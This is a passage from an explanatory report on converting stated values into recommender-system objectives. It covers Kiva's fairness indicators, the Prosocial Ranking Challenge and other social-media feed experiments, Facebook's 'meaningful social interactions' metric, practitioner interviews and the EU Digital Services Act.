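| Interactional | Depth of information given to lenders | Yes, for example by the length of each profile |
| Interactional | Quality of that information | No, it needs human judgement |
| Procedural | Loan characteristics, such as time remaining, category and amount | Yes |
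| Procedural | Share of users who search rather than rely on recommendations | Yes, if Kiva logs how people reach a loan |
| Procedural | What users think of the algorithmic tools | No, it needs a survey |
| Distributive | Risk to the lender against impact on the borrower | Partly: Kiva records repayments, but impact needs follow-up |
| Distributive | Feedback on whether people find outcomes fair | No, it needs a survey |

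Some of these aren't yet measures, because a borrower's gender or a loan's category becomes informative only when Kiva compares results between groups. In their discussion, the researchers suggest measuring funding rates by borrower demographics, loan type, region and lending partner. Kiva could probably calculate these rates from its loan records.

The indicators also differ in what an algorithm could do with them. If loans from one region have a low funding rate, SCRUF-D can move them up. If a survey shows that lenders find the recommendations confusing, there are no particular loans to move, but Kiva would have reason to rewrite an explanation or add a control. If Kiva built only the indicators that fit a ranking algorithm, most would measure distributive justice, or the fairness of outcomes. Yet the researchers turned to organisational justice because fairness of outcomes left out so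 much of what staff cared about.

When asked for three key indicators, workshop participants most often chose funding rates for loans that were about to expire or nearly funded, and lender conversion, roughly the share of lenders who go on to lend again. Lender conversion isn't among the nine in the table. Staff defended it by arguing that returning lenders bring more money for borrowers. That is plausible, but conversion is also a typical business measure, and it could rise while the same popular borrowers received all the extra money. *Smiles in Profiles* says Kiva pursues both more transactions and a more equal distribution of funds, and conversion directly tracks only the first.

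Participants couldn't agree on how to combine the indicators into an overall verdict, because nobody knew how improving one would affect the others. One employee proposed weighting each indicator, watching the results and adjusting the weights. The researchers don't try to produce a single score. They want departments to use the indicators to discuss problems together, even if each department sees different problems in the same numbers. For example, staff who work with borrowers could explain how hard it is to take a good photograph, while those who work with lenders could show which pictures attract money.

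### What Kiva uses, and who is still missing

Kiva personalises its recommendations and uses featured loans and impact ratings to encourage lenders to fund different kinds of loans. The 2026 paper doesn't report that SCRUF-D is running on the live site, but the researchers have shared all their findings with Kiva, which may have used some without announcing it. The paper describes a dashboard of justice indicators as future work. Even a finished dashboard would only display measures to employees, who would have to decide whether to change the ranking.

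No borrowers took part in any of these studies. In the workshops, employees spoke for borrowers, lenders and lending partners. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that involving borrowers around the world raises problems of language, logistics and ethics. They suggest working through local partners or letting people contribute remotely in their own time, but warn that the most vocal and available people could then have too much influence.

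Another drawback of working through partners is that a borrower who dislikes how a partner has presented her may not want to tell that partner, because it helps her get her loan. But borrowers must be reachable, because Kiva reports that 90% of them say their quality of life has improved. Whoever collects those answers could also ask borrowers whether their photograph and story represent them fairly.

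## Testing whether a value-based ranking has the intended effect

To find out whether a new ranking serves a value, a team has to compare it with the old one. Kiva's finding that 90% of borrowers report a better quality of life doesn't show what its ranking contributed, because nobody knows how those borrowers would have fared under a different ranking. The right comparison depends on what the team wants to know.

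### Four questions and four kinds of test

| Question | Suitable test | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the list change as intended? | Offline analysis | Run both rankings on the same stored data | How anyone responds |
| Do users notice? | Blinded comparison | Show people both lists without labels | Whether the change does them any good |
| Did people's lives or attitudes change? | Long field experiment | Give randomly chosen people the new ranking for weeks or months, and survey them and a control group | What would happen if everyone had it |
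| What did it cost others? | A/B test, with a measure for each group | Randomly assign users to two versions and compare what they do | Costs that the data don't record |

People can notice a change in ranking even if it doesn't have the intended effect. For example, many people could tell value-ranked feeds apart from X's, but that doesn't show whether the feeds reflected their values. It also isn't always a bad sign when people don't notice a change. If a music service gives new artists more exposure and listeners can't tell, it has helped the artists without making the service much worse for listeners.

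A/B tests quickly show changes in clicks or viewing time, but they are less suited to measuring effects on providers. Suppose the music service tests its bonus for new artists on 1% of listeners, and the bonus doubles one singer's plays among them. Her total plays grow by only about 1%, so the test can't show whether doubling them would keep her on the service. The service would learn more by switching a whole country to the new ranking and following the artists whose listeners mostly live there.

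Attitudes take longer to study. Outside researchers can study them without the companies' help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, which intercepts the posts a platform sends and reorders them before they appear on the screen.

### A competition to redesign the feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election, the researchers changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension randomly assigned the 9,386 participants to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order.

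The project began with an open call, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), which offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms and announced that the organisers would measure the algorithms' effects on conflict, well-being and information. Expert judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries. Three of the five algorithms in the experiment came from the competition. The researchers chose the other two themselves, partly because they only reorder posts, which makes them simple. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the classifiers behind those two, helped pay for testing them.

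Most of the algorithms promote "bridging" content, which roughly means posts that help divided groups understand each other. The table gives each algorithm's estimated effects compared with the control group. The first two results columns are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
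|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
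| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

The second algorithm shows how the researchers turned an idea about constructive conversation into an objective. Its score for each post was:

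score = average of six constructive qualities − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Divisive persuasion covers things like stereotyping and fearmongering.

In the two groups with reordered feeds, posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle would move them by about a third, so these algorithms kept very little of the platforms' order. Whether the new lists were more constructive depends on whether the classifiers measured the intended qualities. The researchers dropped one quality, nuance, because its classifier mostly picked out long comments. The Diverse Approval team didn't systematically check its bridging scores.

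### From 17,095 installations to 9,386 people

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | About 255,000 |
| Qualified | About 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the survey in January | 3,739 |

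Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and over 80% of that was spent on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. Participants were to get $5 for each of two surveys months later. Many wrote to ask when the money would come, and the researchers suspect that confusion about payment led people to remove the extension.

The participants who quit in the first week probably didn't bias the comparison, because the researchers didn't change anyone's feed until at least 14 days after sign-up. People could have quit later because of the new ranking, but about 53% of both the treated and the control participants answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys. The equal rates are reassuring, though different kinds of people could still have left each group.

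The losses matter more for how widely the results apply. Everyone in the sample did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer and was willing to let researchers record what they saw. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers had also hoped for up to 12,000 answers to the last survey but got fewer than a third of that number, which made small effects harder to detect.

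### What moved and what didn't

The main attitude outcome was affective polarisation, which means liking one's own party's supporters more than the other party's. Participants rated both groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and said how comfortable they would be having friends from each. Across all five algorithms, an index of these answers fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The gap between the two thermometer ratings shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

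The evidence for this is fairly weak. The thermometer result isn't significant at the 5% level by itself, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a very slight rise. The index result is significant, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would arise about one time in fifty if the algorithms had no effect. But *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the trial. The more outcomes researchers test, the likelier it is that one will show an effect by chance, and a strict correction for ten would require a p-value below 0.005. The result does have some support, because four of the five algorithms aimed specifically at polarisation and all five estimates are in the same direction.

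The evidence that people had a worse experience is stronger. The researchers asked participants whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations (p ≈ 0.002), with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounting for most of the drop. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that news about the other side may simply be depressing, and admits that the team had no real cycle of user testing.

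There was no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or political knowledge. Even Add News, whose designers wanted to increase knowledge, didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. Trust in people generally, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook (about −7%), 0.2 less on Reddit (about −11%) and 0.32 more on X (about +11%). The percentages are this large because average use was low. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 0.2 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5% level.

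However, these published averages may describe only the two reordering algorithms, not all five. They are almost identical to the results the researchers give for those two alone, including the rise of 0.319 minutes on X. The five algorithms' separate estimates for X average only +0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval cut time there by half a minute. The general conclusion that a change of this kind needn't reduce engagement still has support, since two of the five algorithms significantly increased time on X.

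Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience, but the experiment was too small to show whether it works better than the other four algorithms. Its result is also probably partly due to chance, because it was the one that looked best out of five. A platform that wanted to use it should test it again.

### Why the Facebook experiments found nothing

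Some much larger studies had given researchers reason to expect no effect. During the 2020 election, Meta worked with academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which Meta ranked lower everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Over three months, content from these sources fell from 54% to 36% of what treated users saw. The experiment included 23,377 people and found no measurable change in any of eight political attitudes. Other experiments in the series, which brought back a chronological feed or removed reshared posts, also found no effect on polarisation.

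These results don't contradict the Challenge. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but the Challenge's average effect was less than a quarter of that size, so their experiment could easily have missed it. The changes to the feed were also different. Meta reduced posts from like-minded people on any topic and mostly replaced them with posts from politically neutral sources, so users saw only slightly more from the other side. Stray thinks the choice of algorithms most likely explains the different results, but the difference in precision could explain them just as well.

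Switching an algorithm off may also fail to undo its earlier effects, as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found on X. Nature Asia points out that the Meta experiments couldn't determine whether early exposure to the algorithm had already shaped users' views.

### Changing what people see on X and Bluesky

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) targeted content much more narrowly. The researchers used a list of eight attitudes that threaten democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of these. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people used X with the researchers' extension for ten days.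 The first three days were a baseline, and for the next seven the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them.

People who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Each result was only just significant, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effect appears in both directions. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer flagged posts, but by the end of the experiment there was no significant difference in emotions.

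Most participants (74.2%) said the extension had not affected their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also shows that a platform could shift its users' political feelings without most of them realising.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 found by Piccardi and colleagues and see signs that the result is replicable. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. In the Challenge, people seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant separately.

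The two versions of the X study also seem to differ on engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant effect on time spent or on the rate of likes. According to ScienceBlog's coverage of the version published in *Science* in 2025, people who saw fewer flagged posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts overall. A platform that relied only on the preprint might underestimate how much the change would reduce engagement.

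An extension has to start from the feed that a platform sends. Bluesky lets outsiders build whole feeds, and William Brady and colleagues used this in a registered report, a type of study whose plan a journal reviews before the results are in. As Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes, they randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

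- an engagement-based feed like those of the big platforms
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the small number of people who post a great deal

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. The feeds did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

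The engagement feed also distorted people's sense of what others found acceptable, but two accounts from the same university differ on the direction. Northwestern's press release quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was.

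Participants in the Challenge reported slightly worse experiences and those in Brady's study reported more enjoyment, but the studies had different baselines. The Challenge compared its algorithms with feeds that Facebook, Reddit and X had refined for years. Brady's team compared theirs with an engagement feed they had built themselves, which may have been easier to improve on.

### A filter that made people feel worse

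*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic content on Facebook, X and Reddit worsened users' mental health, although it might have been expected to improve it. For six weeks, an extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. Relative to the control group, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on a standard questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points.

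The design rules out some simple explanations. Half of the control group had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and their symptoms didn't change, so a shorter or disrupted feed alone doesn't explain the effect. People with the filter were no more likely than others to say their social media experience had changed. The effect was also similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025.

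The researchers' best explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A friend's rude post also tells you what your friends are arguing about, so filtering out the post removed that information too. In line with this, the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. However, the analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. The researchers also began asking about loneliness partway through, so there is less data for this explanation than for the main result.

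The Challenge, which shared some researchers and software with this trial, found no change in well-being when it moved toxic posts down. Its estimate for that algorithm was precise enough to rule out a fall of 0.15 standard deviations. But its survey covered good spirits and restful sleep, not symptoms, and people could still find the toxic posts by scrolling. A platform might therefore be safer moving such posts down than hiding them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling them and letting users decide whether to look, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers.

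They also stress that their results don't make moderation pointless, because other research links online hate speech to violence against minorities. A filter can leave its user worse off and still protect other people. A trial that surveys only users will miss that benefit, just as it would miss harm to musicians or borrowers.

### Do such small effects matter?

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move the typical treated user from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 49th. The average thermometer gap was around 40 degrees, so a fall of 1.5 degrees narrows it by about 4%.

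Stray and colleagues point out that the gap in America has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so their result would reverse two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger, but mostly it shows how slowly polarisation has built up. Their better argument is that one-off exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce polarisation by 5.4 degrees on average but the effect tends to fade, whereas a platform can keep a ranking in place indefinitely.

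They also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. The extension didn't reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarised users might also share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that brought them readers. These effects are plausible, but the test didn't measure them. Goodhart's law would also apply to a compassion score.

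An average also doesn't show how many people changed. A fall of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5, or that one person in twenty moved by 30 and the rest didn't change. The second result would matter much more if the people who moved were those most hostile to the other party.

If a reduction in polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations is important across a hundred million users, so is a fall of 0.038 in the quality of their experience. A company would have to weigh the two effects against each other, and could set guardrails on both.

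Finally, Tucker and Allen (2025) warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that later changes to a platform can invalidate earlier findings. X has rebuilt its ranking since 2024, so an algorithm that improved on the old feed might do better or worse against the current one.

### Whose goal was it?

No one running these experiments began by asking users what they wanted their feeds to achieve. In the Challenge, the organisers chose the outcomes, researchers submitted algorithms, and expert judges ranked the algorithms by scientific interest and practicality. Participants' experience got slightly worse, although the team had said in the recruitment survey that it was "trying to make a better user experience". The team also said it would make small changes to what people saw, but didn't mention polarisation.

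The researchers had a good scientific reason to tell participants so little, since people who know the purpose of a trial may adjust their answers. But this limits what the Challenge can show about values. It provides evidence that a ranking can reduce polarisation a little, but none about whether participants wanted that. Some may think that strong dislike of the other party is justified. Others might welcome feeling warmer towards opponents but object to feeling cooler towards their own side, which the researchers estimate made up about half of the change.

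If the underlying value is a peaceful democracy, a lower affective polarisation score may be a poor measure of progress towards it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some political scientists find little connection between affective polarisation and support for political violence or undemocratic behaviour. In the Challenge, polarisation fell but support for violence did not.

Researchers could consult users and still keep their trials blinded. Before the trial, a separate panel of users could help choose the outcomes and decide how much worse an experience they would accept for a given benefit. At the end, the researchers could tell participants what had changed and what effect it had, then let them pick which feed to keep.

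Several members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and similar apps choose or create such feeds. The number of people who still use one after a few months would be better evidence of what users want than anything in the experiments so far. However, people who choose a less divisive feed are probably not those who most dislike the other party.

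## Why stated values seldom become objectives on large platforms

Unlike outside researchers, a company can change its platform's objective for everyone at once. Facebook did this in January 2018, citing its users' well-being. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened because the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

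In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that Facebook would rank posts higher if they came from friends and family or "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". To find such posts, it would predict which ones a person might want to discuss with friends. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that research had found passive viewing worse for well-being than interacting with people, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

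The company also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The stated aim may still have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned both an "ethical duty" to users and the risk that they would leave an app that was bad for them. But the company was now using a single number for both purposes.

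Facebook had little over a month to design that number, which it called meaningful social interactions (MSI). According to Metz's CNN Business report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analysed experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would then write. The experiments measured what keeps people posting, which may not be what they find meaningful.

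| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report a different number of points for replies to invitations, but the two accounts otherwise agree. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only by belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. It then arranged the feed to maximise this interaction.

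Suppose a friend's baby photo gets 40 likes and two long comments, all from friends, whose interactions count in full. It earns 40 + 2 × 30 = 100 points. A provocative news story that gets 10 likes and 20 long comments from strangers earns (10 + 20 × 30) × 0.3 = 183. The story scores higher despite the discount for strangers, because one long comment from a stranger is worth nine likes from friends. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five or so different words, so "You are a horrible person" would qualify but "Congratulations!" would not.

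### What Facebook's researchers found

Some results were good. People found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and the decline in comments slowed. The number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, the change increased the time people spent looking at the feed.

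When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One of his examples was a BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

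Political parties adapted too. One party in Poland told Facebook that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties had an incentive to blame the algorithm for their own negative campaigning, but their explanations fit an independent finding by Facebook's data scientists that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts.

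Facebook changed the formula several times. By September 2018 it was mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries, after finding that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. In spring 2020 it weakened a component that boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. An integrity team responsible for improving content quality wanted to extend this change. The team's leader, Anna Stepanov, reported Zuckerberg's answer in an internal memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Later that year the company planned to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after earlier reducing it from 5 points to 1.5. According to a document on the decision, staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. In August 2021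 Facebook announced that it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook disputed the journalists' conclusions. A spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and a spokeswoman told CNN that Facebook had run three tests before the launch and kept refining the formula. Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, replied to the Journal's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. That is a fair point about any single rejected proposal, and leaked documents are a selective record. But Clegg doesn't discuss the 2018 change or say what the drawbacks of the rejected fix would have been.

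Facebook got further along the chain from value to outcome than most companies. It stated a value, set a goal, consulted users, built a measure and made it the objective. But the measure didn't capture the value, because it counted long comments regardless of what they said. The survey couldn't have prevented this because, as a researcher quoted by Metz points out, the documents don't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook also didn't follow the survey closely. Many users had put a low value on others resharing their posts, yet a reshare without added text counted five times as much as a like.

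Once MSI, a measure meant to represent people's well-being, had become the objective, publishers and political parties tailored their posts to it, as Goodhart's law predicts. The company should have revised the measure when its research showed that the outcome was bad. Instead, Zuckerberg judged the proposed revision by its effect on MSI, the measure it was meant to improve.

### Users and engineers mean different things

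Even without such pressure, the people who build a recommender may understand a value differently from those who use it. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners from a large Chinese platform that sells local services such as restaurant meals. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The researchers took candidate values from the literature and refined them into a set of five with two focus groups.

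| Value | What practitioners emphasised | What users emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Click and purchase rates, with some variety of categories | Finding something good quickly; more that is new but still appealing |
| Privacy | Getting consent and removing identifying details | Also what the system infers about them, and sharing between companies |
| Transparency | A short reason beside each item | An explanation when a recommendation is bad |
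| Fairness | Exposure for less popular merchants; equally good information for all users | Paying the same price as others; no favours for merchants who pay |
| Trustworthiness | Vetting merchants and removing fake reviews | No bad surprises, since one can ruin their trust |

To make recommendations more transparent, the practitioners had added labels such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users hadn't noticed the labels, and others found them uninformative because they praised the item without explaining why it suited the person. Most users didn't mind the lack of transparency when choosing a meal, so better explanations of every recommendation might be wasted effort. They did want to know whether a bad recommendation was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to make money.

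The disagreement about fairness is harder to fix. An engineer could give small restaurants much more exposure without addressing the complaint that regular customers pay more. This could even increase suspicion, because one user assumed that any unfamiliar shop in the list had paid to be there. Users had little direct evidence for such suspicions, and several based them on what they had heard about other platforms. Measuring actual price differences would show whether regular customers do pay more, but a ranking team may not control prices.

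Practitioners also judged the system by its average performance, whereas users remembered its worst recommendations. One woman ignored most irrelevant recommendations, but said that being shown a certain food would make her feel sick and unable to eat anything. A click rate records both kinds of recommendation only as items she didn't click.

The engineers' improvements depended partly on what they could measure. They made lists more diverse with rules such as requiring at least three categories in the top ten. They put off improving novelty directly because nobody had a good metric for it, although almost all the users wanted something different from their usual recommendations.

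The study covers one platform, and 12 of the 20 users were students or technical professionals. Chen and colleagues didn't interview merchants, whose view of fair exposure might differ from both columns. They also dropped user control from their list because interviewees paid it little attention. That may be because little is at stake in ordering dinner, and people might care more about controlling a news feed.

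### How much freedom do practitioners have?

Practitioners could learn about these differences by asking users, but later interviews suggest that few can do so. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), includes interviews with 21 experts on fairness in machine learning from universities and companies. One said that asking users about unreleased features was too great a public relations risk, even if they signed confidentiality agreements. Another had two weeks to ship a model, which left no time to try it with people in every country. Burke and colleagues also conclude from this study that practitioners have little freedom to consult widely, even when they think it would be valuable.

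So the experts improvised. One team created test accounts for imaginary people, such as a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to them. Others learned about problems from social media posts and customer complaints, after somebody had already been harmed. The experts knew these methods were second best. *Pragmatic Fairness*, the published version of the study (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025), calls this search for a good-enough result "satisficing".

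Several experts said they made their systems as fair as possible without letting a business measure fall by more than a set amount, such as a fraction of a per cent of engagement. This limit is a guardrail like the one in the news example, but it protects engagement instead of diversity. A team can still make some progress within it, especially if nobody has looked before for improvements that barely reduce engagement.

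Engineers who build the rankings spend little time on fairness. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 11 of them at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and testing models. Each company had a specialist fairness team, but it typically gave its first comments after a model was running with real users. Most of the engineers could decide whether to act on those comments. One said they would remove a single feature if asked, but anything that took a lot of work needed a broader discussion.

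The legal team, by contrast, joined at the start, when engineers were requesting data, and its rules were clear. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'," one engineer explained. Staffing and regulation have changed since these interviews, which date from 2022. The interviews still suggest that a value is more likely to affect a ranking if someone with authority states it early and precisely.

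### Why worked examples are scarce

Stated values may seldom become objectives because there is no agreed method for converting them. The engineers Yan and colleagues studied typically wrote more than five new fairness metrics per project, relying largely on intuition, and half had trouble reusing their colleagues' earlier metrics because nobody had documented them. Some had thousands of user groups to compare, while most published metrics assume a few. But Facebook turned a value into weights in about a month, and its later problem was refusing to adopt a fix its own staff had already tested. Better methods might have improved the first version of MSI, but they would not have changed the condition Zuckerberg set for revising it.

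**Revenue** explains that condition better. One of Smith's experts said that in industry "money is the thing that dictates everything", and others had to link fairness to a business measure to get managers' support. Swedish Radio, which did put a public value into its ranking, doesn't depend on advertising. But ARD also depends little on advertising, and it measured diversity without optimising for it. Acting on a value can also help the business. One expert called a group of badly served users a "market vulnerability", and Kuaishou and Meta reported that satisfaction and engagement rose together when they used predicted survey answers. Revenue therefore seems to limit which values become objectives to those that help the business or cost it very little.

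Some of the apparent scarcity may come from secrecy. Burke and colleagues maintain that recommendation platforms routinely balance several groups' interests but are reluctant to discuss it. They found a rare admission at the bottom of a Spotify page, which says that commercial considerations may influence recommendations in some cases. Companies have some good reasons for keeping quiet. A practitioner at the Chinese platform feared that competitors would copy its system, and merchants or musicians who knew the formula could exploit it. But when X published its weights, they were mostly for predicted engagement. Other platforms could be doing work on values that they don't disclose, but outsiders have no grounds for assuming that they are.

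**Unpublished success** is a version of the same explanation, and is almost impossible to test from outside. Companies like good publicity, so they announce some successes, but they usually report a rise in satisfaction without saying how much weight they gave it. A company that published the full trade-off would have to admit how much more fairness or well-being it could have achieved but chose not to. The Facebook documents are also a reason not to assume that the hidden record is better than the public one, although a whistleblower is unlikely to leak evidence of success.

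For university researchers, **lack of data and access** is often decisive. Standard datasets contain very little about anyone except the people who receive recommendations, so a researcher can't calculate, for example, how income is distributed among musicians. Browser extensions and Bluesky's open feeds now let researchers get around part of this problem. Access to a company doesn't always solve it either, since two of Smith's experts had worked on fairness inside companies without having demographic data to compare groups.

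**Short projects** matter least of the six reasons, because more time helps only if somebody is willing and able to use it to change the ranking. Deadlines clearly limit consultation, and a modelling team may tell the fairness team to come back in three to six months. But researchers have worked with Kiva for years without reporting that their algorithm is running on the live site, and Facebook had three years to correct MSI.

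These explanations apply at different stages. A lack of methods mostly stops a value from becoming a good measure. Revenue and the question of who has authority mostly stop a measure from becoming an objective. Secrecy limits how many cases outsiders can learn from.

### What the law requires

Legislators could provide some of that authority. The European Union's Digital Services Act has three sets of duties that directly concern recommenders. The last two apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

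| Duty | What the platform must do | Effect on the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the ranking (Article 27) | State the main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them | Discloses it |
| Manage systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | At least once a year, assess risks to matters such as elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being, then reduce them | May change it, but the company proposes how |
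| Offer an alternative (Article 38) | Provide at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling | Changes it only for people who choose the alternative |

Facebook could have complied with Article 27 in 2018 by explaining that it gave most weight to comments because conversation brings people together. The explanation would have been useful to readers, but it would not have changed the feed. The duty to reduce risks goes further, since adapting a recommender is one of the measures the law lists. But because the duty sets no target, an engineer may see it as closer to the fairness team's advice than to the legal team's clear "no".

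The requirement to offer an alternative feed is firmer, and a Dutch court has enforced it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta. It ordered the company to make the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier for Dutch users to reach, and to remember users' choice instead of returning them to the personalised feed. Meta said it would appeal. Such an order can help people who want a different feed, but everyone else keeps the default feed and its existing objective. Chronological feeds also have a bias, because they favour accounts that post often.

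Other enforcement has mostly concerned disclosure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Better access would help outsiders test a ranking, but wouldn't change it. The Commission came closer to regulating what a recommender optimises in February 2026, when it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It cited the personalised recommender along with features such as infinite scroll. It suggested that TikTok adapt the recommender, but TikTok's engineers would still have to decide what to optimise for instead.

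Platforms have also added topic controls. Instagram's Your Algorithm, introduced in December 2025, shows people the short-video topics it has inferred they like and lets them ask for more or less of each. TikTok has sliders for broad topics. These tools let people correct what the system has inferred about their interests, but don't let them change how much a comment counts relative to a like. Someone who asks for more politics may still get the angriest political videos if those attract the most engagement.

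### A checklist for a team's own system

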